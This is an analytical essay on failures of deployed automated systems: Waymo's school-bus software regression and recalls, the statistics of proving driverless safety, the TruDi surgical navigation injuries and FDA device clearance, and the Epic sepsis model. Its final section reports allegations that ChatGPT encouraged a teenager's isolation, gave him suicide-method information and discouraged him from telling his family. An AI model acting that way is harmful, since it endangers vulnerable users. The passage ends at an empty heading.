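In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall some 2.2 million Teslas for accelerating without warning, which the petitioner blamed on an electronic flaw. The agency reviewed complaints and data from Tesla, found no evidence linking the theory to the reported incidents, and concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* presents this as proof that no systemic electronic defect exists. NHTSA's wording is more careful, and the agency said it would review any new information. The petition did not concern Autopilot or FSD, so its rejection isn't evidence about either system. It does show why even a large number of driver complaints is poor evidence of a defect, since a driver who presses the wrong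 pedal can sincerely believe that the car accelerated by itself.

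## Waymo: school buses, software recalls and proof by mileage

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. When one of them does something dangerous, there is no distracted driver to complicate the question of cause, as there was in George McGee's crash in Key Largo. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive, so its record is the best one for studying how to tell whether a driverless car is safe enough. There is good evidence that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. But the cars developed a fault around school buses after 100 million miles of driving, and Waymo may not have fully corrected it.

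### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended the stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The car first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front and past the stop sign while students were getting off, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children.

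NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then covering about 2 million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that there had been similar incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

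Waymo's engineers identified a cause that October, and the company describes it in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other vehicles with priority. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and made the car drive on.

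Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated the software in every car so that it no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December. Because Waymo owns the cars and had already updated them, the recall was largely a formal record. Waymo had similarly recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 over a problem with chains and gates, six months after it began replacing the software involved. The December filing reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations, the last of them on 14 November. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

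The Austin district disagreed, writing that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", GovTech reports. It counted at least five passes after Waymo told it about a fix. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took 12 days.

That explanation doesn't cover the incident of 12 January 2026, which the NTSB describes in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. It sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a car wait for a remote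 operator if it cannot locate everyone around it. The car in Austin did wait, but the operator gave the wrong answer. The November update changed which rule the software put first, so it could not prevent an operator's mistake.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and that the query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later school bus passes. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus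 Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Without that total, the fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show how well it worked. The faulty release ran on most of the fleet for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose the cars passed ten buses a month before the fix and three a month during the next eight months of school. Then 24 of the 44 incidents would come after an update that had cut the monthly rate by 70%. Waymo had promised more than that, and the growth of its fleet would also affect the count. Its statement about citations is encouraging but limited, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car, and schools close for the summer.

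### Why the fix was hard to confirm

In regression testing, engineers rerun tests that the previous version of a program passed, to see whether a change has broken anything. The school-bus fault was a regression, because the features for keeping out of a bus's way already existed and caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed the predictions. A test with a stopped bus could have caught the fault, but only in a scene where the new predictions were wrong.

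Retraining a neural network can make it perform worse in scenes that nobody thought to test. Suppose a network estimates how likely a stopped bus is to pull away, and the car moves if the estimate is above 50%. If retraining raises the estimate for one bus from 48% to 52%, the car drives on where it used to wait. Developers would not detect this change from the network's average score, which may well have improved.

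To check a fix, engineers can replay the recorded scenes with the new software and see whether the car stays stopped. If it does, they know it handles those buses, but the next bus may be half hidden by a lorry, or other drivers may be streaming past it, as in Austin. A recording also becomes less useful as soon as the new software behaves differently from the old, because the other road users in it can't react. Engineers then need to simulate how people would have responded, and the simulation can be wrong.

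They also have to check that the car doesn't stay stopped too readily. It might block a street behind a parked bus whose driver forgot to turn off the lights.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days later. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

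The car had been travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*. Waymo said that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison is with a human who was also driving at 17 mph. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs roughly 26 feet to stop from 17 mph, but only about 12 feet from 10 mph. A driver who had slowed down for the crowd might not have hit the child, though many drivers would not have slowed down.

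NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact, a question Cruise had neglected. The NTSB opened its own investigation. Press coverage of both investigations in November 2026 reported no results.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 concerned less common situations. In April an empty car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded stretch of road, then drove into it. In May Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

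NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the construction-zone recall that followed in June. On 11 and 19 April six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, and finished updating them on 29 June.

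Waymo said the freeway incidents may have happened because the software did not recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software put a sensible rule about not blocking buses above a more important one. Leveson used train doors to illustrate the same kind of conflict between safety requirements. Engineers have to rank each new rule against the existing ones, and 50 rules make 1,225 pairs.

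The seven cars in the Bay Area made the same mistake on the same day, which can happen when cars share software. The shared software also allowed a faster response than would be possible with human drivers. Waymo imposed the second restriction the day after the incidents, and once the update was ready, it reached the whole fleet in two weeks.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these incidents, a large body of evidence indicates that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, published by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in Traffic Injury Prevention, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for road and vehicle type. They counted crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious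 injury. Waymo's rate was lower in all three categories, by more than chance could plausibly explain.

They also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the types showed a significant increase. In late 2025 Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

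Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers overall, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which suggests that Waymo's newer cars explain at most a small part of its advantage. Waymo employees also co-wrote this study, with researchers from the insurer Swiss Re, but the claims come from people outside the company who want compensation.

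The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), the institute found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo advertises larger reductions, but the institute's figure covers a different set of crashes, including minor ones in which somebody else ran into the Waymo car.

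Even independent researchers depend on the operators for much of their data. The companies supply the mileage and write the crash reports that NHTSA publishes. In a single-author preprint, Jang had a language model read the narratives in these reports and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The coded data on points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the difference to how operators describe the crashes. The coded data are therefore a better basis for research than the narratives.

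Jang used those data to compare the types of crashes involving automated and human-driven cars, which can be done without mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars, most of them Waymo's, ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Abrupt braking could produce a similar pattern by causing driverless cars to be hit more often, but Jang found no sign of this.

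Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them are empty. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who can be hurt. Among crashes in the more serious category, someone was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap. Having no one in the car to injure is a real reduction in injuries per mile. But someone choosing between a Waymo and a human taxi driver will be in the car either way, and should expect a smaller advantage than the injury rate per mile suggests.

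The benchmark of average human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. It is the right comparison if Waymo's rides replace a cross-section of ordinary driving, but it overstates Waymo's advantage if they mostly replace driving by sober professionals. The choice of benchmark also affects the argument that delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths. Still, drivers would have to be implausibly careful to close a gap of 80 or 90%.

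### The rule of three

These comparisons cover crashes and injuries. Deaths are so much rarer that a fleet can drive for years without producing enough data to tell whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is approximately e^(−*rn*). If no deaths occur, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

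e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drivers in the United States are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.2/100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a death. At 2 million miles a week, that takes about two years and five months. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles.

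A fleet also needs to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing:

| True deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of driving 250 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (human average) | 5% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 47% |
| 0.12 | 74% |

A fleet that halved road deaths would fail this test nearly four times out of five, so failing it is poor evidence that a car is dangerous.

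Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. Using a slightly lower human death rate, they arrived at a test distance of 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12 and a half years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A target like aviation's one failure in a billion hours requires a far longer test. They also rejected running several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, because nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

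Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate would have been 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human average. The comparison is also inexact because the human figure includes rural roads and fast highways, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. It also counts deaths regardless of who caused them, so a fair tally for Waymo would include deaths in crashes where another driver hit one of its cars.

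Tesla has far less driverless mileage. In October 2026 it reported zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that the site says it wrote with AI and then edited. By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit at

3 ÷ 3,110,000 ≈ 0.96 injuries per million miles,

or about one. The same calculation for deaths gives 96 per 100 million miles, 80 times the human average. Average human drivers would also cover 3.11 million miles without a death about 96% of the time, so Tesla's clean record says almost nothing about fatal crashes.

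The miles were also relatively easy. Tesla keeps its driverless cars to slow streets and parking lots, and the median speed before a crash in its 43 driverless-taxi reports to NHTSA was 1 mph. The total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor in the car and miles driven by test cars with steering wheels. Two of those test cars were in crashes in September that caused minor injuries. Counting driverless miles separately is reasonable, but companies usually remove the human first where driving is easiest, so the result may not hold on motorways.

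The rule works much better for common events. To show that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters in a row in which no car passed the bus, or about one encounter for each car in the fleet. It could settle much of the dispute over its fix by publishing how many stopped buses its cars encountered and how many they passed.

### Miles driven by older software

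The derivation assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus fault, so none of those miles could have revealed the fault. The faulty release ran for about two months before Waymo replaced it, covering about 17 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. With no deaths in that time, the upper limit would be about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 15 times the human average.

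Resetting the mileage count to zero after every update would be too strict, because no company could ever prove anything about deaths. Most of the software and hardware stays the same between releases, and a fleet with very few crashes over several years and many updates has probably been managing its updates well. But that judgment depends on how carefully the company tests each release as well as on its mileage, and outsiders can see the mileage but very little of the testing.

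Independent testers could reduce that dependence. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. They found that it had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also discovered previously unknown dangerous situations. Problems this frequent are easy to detect. Testers would be much more likely to miss a fault like Waymo's, which appears only when one rule overrides another in front of a stopped bus, unless their tests included a stopped bus.

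## Medical AI: TruDi and device recalls

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reports of malfunctions and injuries rose sharply after 2021, when Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and the company that now owns TruDi denies any connection. Waymo publishes its mileage, but nobody publishes the number of operations that use TruDi, so it is hard to tell how much the risk changed, if at all.

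### How TruDi locates an instrument

Surgeons who treat chronic sinusitis work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. In a sinuplasty, a common procedure, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus so it drains better. A thin camera shows the surface in front of the instrument but not what lies behind the bone, so surgeons also use navigation systems.

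The clearance file for TruDi's third version, copied on Innolitics's website, describes how the system tracks an instrument. Staff load a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation and use a probe to align the scan with the patient's face. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the computer works out the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movements. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

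If the sensor is badly calibrated or the scan is misaligned, the icon appears in the wrong place. The surgeon may believe the tip is in the middle of an air-filled sinus when it is touching the wall. In the sphenoid sinus, the deepest one, that wall can be less than a millimetre of bone with a carotid artery behind it. An injury to the artery can cause a stroke, and a hole in the base of the skull can let the fluid around the brain leak through the nose.

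TruDi's accuracy specification is a root-mean-square error of 2 mm, which describes the typical error, not the maximum. If errors are normally distributed and scatter equally in all directions, a system that just met the specification would be off by more than 3 mm about 8% of the time. TruDi's error in simulated operations was about 1.2 mm.

According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Acclarent said the new software used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. By that description, machine learning labels the scan and plans a route, while magnetic tracking locates the instrument. A wrong label could steer a surgeon towards an artery even if the instrument's icon was in the right place. A misplaced icon needs a different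 explanation, such as a bug elsewhere in the same update.

### Eight reports before, at least 100 after

In the about three years TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. In these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

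Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the device or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that a single report cannot establish blame. The FDA itself warns of this, and adds that the reports often lack detail and sometimes describe the same incident twice. But these limits do not explain why the reports became so much more frequent.

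Reports rose from 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), a roughly ninefold increase. The risk per operation could still have stayed the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, or if they used it three times as often and were three times as likely to report a problem. Such growth is possible for a fairly new product.

The injury figures are less certain because only one injury was reported in the earlier period. If the risk and the yearly number of operations had stayed the same, there would be about a 2% chance of a split at least as lopsided as one injury before and ten after. If the yearly number of operations had doubled but the risk had not changed, the chance would be about 15%. Both figures also assume that surgeons were equally likely to report an injury in both periods.

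In September 2023 Acclarent wrote to hospitals about a fault in TruDi and asked them to report any problems. Such letters can prompt reports that nobody would otherwise have filed, as can lawsuits and news coverage.

TruDi also had faults with no obvious connection to machine learning. In March 2019 Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration errors made the system display the tip's orientation wrongly, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020). A larger recall began on 12 November 2021, weeks after the AI announcement. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) records that the recall covered 1,543 badly calibrated suction instruments and lists carotid artery damage as a possible result. Some of the later reports could therefore involve instruments that would have given surgeons wrong readings under the old software too.

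The September 2023 fault is better evidence against the software. TruDi showed a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position, which could lead to a fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the skull base. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and the number of systems as 141, but does not mention AI.

### Data that could establish the cause

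The most useful data would be the number of operations each month under each software version, including whether the surgeon used the AI features. Hospitals rarely install an update on the same day, so researchers could compare each hospital's injury rate before and after its own upgrade. If the rate rose at each hospital soon after it upgraded, growing sales and news coverage would be poor explanations for the increase.

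Researchers would also need the dates of the injuries, because a report filed in 2024 may concern an operation in 2021. They would need reports about competing systems to see whether surgeons had simply become more willing to complain. A natural comparison would be Stryker's Scopis software, which is in the same FDA product category as TruDi and is the subject of FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Scopis ENT Software* (2024).

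For an individual patient, the device's logs matter more than any rate. Investigators would want the original scan, the record of how well it lined up with the patient's head, the sensor readings, and the labels and path shown on the screen. They could then run the same data through the old and new software. If both versions put the instrument's icon in the same wrong place, machine learning probably did not cause the error. If only the new version marked a path through an artery as safe, there would be a strong case against that version. A scan taken after the operation could show where the instrument had gone. The NTSB used Uber's logs to reconstruct Elaine Herzberg's death, but no comparable analysis of a TruDi injury is public.

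### The two Texas lawsuits

Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022, the date given in a court filing cited by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. She spent five days in intensive care, and a fundraising page for her family said doctors had removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell.

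Donna Fernihough had the same procedure with the same surgeon in May 2023 and suffered a stroke that day. Her suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly "as a marketing tool", set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and went ahead despite Dean's warning that it had problems. Reuters could not verify these claims because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

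Before suing Acclarent, Ralph tried to question the company to find out whether she had a case. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), the appeals court opinion that refused her request, recounts what her lawyer knew at that point. Dean's records suggested that he did not know he was near the carotid artery. A representative of the company that had monitored Ralph's nerves during the operation indicated that everything seemed to be working properly. The lawyer called this evidence inconclusive and wanted to know whether the software was "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". The court held that Ralph had not shown why she needed the answer before filing a suit, and it did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

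She then sued in Dallas County, and in January 2025 her lawyers were still asking the court to make Dean produce evidence. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed TruDi. The clearance file for the second version, also copied by Innolitics, partly supports the distribution claim because it lists Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the physical manufacturer. However, the FDA's 2023 recall record lists Acclarent under "recalling firm/manufacturer".

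The two women had the same surgeon, which complicates both claims. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it through 2024, at least $135,000 of it connected with TruDi. He presumably knew the device well, which makes simple misuse less likely. But his technique or equipment could also be the common factor in the two operations. Both suits were still pending in February 2026, so no court had yet decided what caused either stroke.

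### Clearance by comparison with an older device

TruDi reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the FDA's usual route for moderate-risk devices. A maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs but usually not for 510(k) devices. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices typically cite predicates that had no AI.

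For TruDi's third version, engineers compared its position readings with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software and simulated an operation. The file states that clinical data was not necessary. Comparison with a robot is a sensible way to measure the accuracy of magnetic tracking, because the robot's position is known more precisely than a surgeon could measure a position in a patient. A trial would also be a poor way to detect rare injuries. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one operation in 1,000 injures an artery would take 3,000 operations without an injury. But bench tests cannot show how surgeons respond to a suggested path, or whether the labels are right in a patient with unusual anatomy.

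Comparison with a predicate can also let performance decline gradually. The error in simulated use was 0.63 mm for Acclarent's earlier navigation system, 1.1 mm for the second version of TruDi and 1.2 mm for the third. All are well within the 2 mm specification, and the tests may not have been identical, since the second version covered more of the skull. But each version was compared only with its immediate predecessor, and the error nearly doubled between the earlier system and the third version of TruDi.

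### Changing the software after clearance

A maker that changes a cleared device must seek a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker initially makes that judgement itself, and records its reasons if it decides no new clearance is needed.

It is not clear how Acclarent handled the 2021 change. The FDA cleared TruDi's second version in January 2020 and the third in July 2023, after both women's operations. The file for the third version compares it with the second and doesn't mention machine learning. It lists manual editing of segmentation as new, which suggests that the software could already divide up the scan automatically. This is consistent with Acclarent adding AI under the 2020 clearance but doesn't prove that it did. In the Texas case, Acclarent's lawyer offered Ralph an affidavit about whether the AI had FDA approval.

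Since December 2022, makers have had another option under US law, a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a model on scans from new machines, and explains how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass and how it will control the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change the plan covers without applying again. TechTarget reports that the agency finalised non-binding guidance at the end of 2024 to simplify approval of AI devices. The third version of TruDi had no such plan, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2023). It went through an abbreviated review for modified devices, which took 28 days.

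These plans suit machine learning better than a fresh review of every update, and they require the manufacturer to set a pass mark before it sees the results. But the tests cover only what the manufacturer has thought of, so a retrained model could lose accuracy on patients with uncommon anatomy without anyone noticing, much as Waymo's update did with school buses.

The FDA also needs people who can judge the plans. Former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing such software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesman for the health department said the FDA applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and was still recruiting.

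### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). It counted a recall once for each device affected, so one fault that affected five products counted as five recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

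About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference could arise because many AI devices are new, and one cleared in 2023 could not have had a fifth-year recall by 2024. But recalls also cluster early in the study's survival analysis, which accounts for how long researchers followed each device. In that analysis, 3.4% of devices had a first recall in year one, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

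The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020. Validation could be a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, but neither had most AI devices that were never recalled.

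The odds ratio is more informative but does not show that validation prevents recalls. The researchers did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and people find faults sooner in widely used products. Wider use might also help explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices, accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but say this needs further study. They also relied on public summaries of validation, left out software fixes not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

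A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The statistical method pulled weak effects towards zero, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier result. Requiring more clinical testing may well be a good idea, but these studies are modest evidence for it.

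Neither study counted injuries. A company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and a company that never looks for faults will have few recalls.

### The Epic sepsis model

Recall figures also omit software that in practice never needed FDA clearance. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplied a sepsis prediction model without FDA clearance. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve the chances of survival. The model calculated a risk score from the patient's record and could alert staff when the score was high.

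In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known independent test of the original version, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 843 of the stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, 18% of the total, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

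The researchers also measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so for most of the others, doctors would have received an alert about a problem they had already acted on.

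These results are for a version of the model that Epic has since revised. In 2022 the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Each hospital that does so has a different version, which needs to be tested separately.

Later research on the original model was mixed. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the model's scores from before doctors suspected sepsis were little better than chance. But a mediocre model can still help if the hospital organises a quick response to its alerts. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022, patients whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

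A missed sepsis alert leaves much less evidence than a navigation error in sinus surgery. A surgeon who punctures an artery knows at once that something has gone wrong and has an obvious reason to suspect the navigation system. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the patient gets worse in the way sepsis patients often do, so nobody has a reason to report the software. However, the FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors using AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and said its device had missed only one event and that no patients were harmed.

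A missing alert is less dangerous than a misplaced icon in one respect. The icon can lead a surgeon to cause harm he would otherwise have avoided, whereas a missing alert leaves the patient no worse off than in a hospital without the model, if the staff remain as watchful as before. Automation complacency makes that doubtful, especially for nurses who have seen the model give many correct alerts. Wong and colleagues could count the missed patients because they started from everyone who had developed sepsis, whom a hospital would not find by reviewing only its alerts.

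## ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, found more than 3,000 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone. OpenAI confirmed that the logs were genuine but said they lacked the "full context", according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). His parents and OpenAI mostly disagree about how the conversations affected him and whether the company is legally responsible for that effect.

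### What the family alleges

Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that in just over six months the chatbot made itself his only confidant and displaced his family and friends (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*). They say he repeatedly told it that he was thinking of suicide, and that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family.

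According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's argument that OpenAI could have built a way to cut off these conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

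The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025. The complaint says Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits the family's theory, but Adam may also have talked to the chatbot more because his condition was worsening for other reasons. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn.

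### OpenAI's answer

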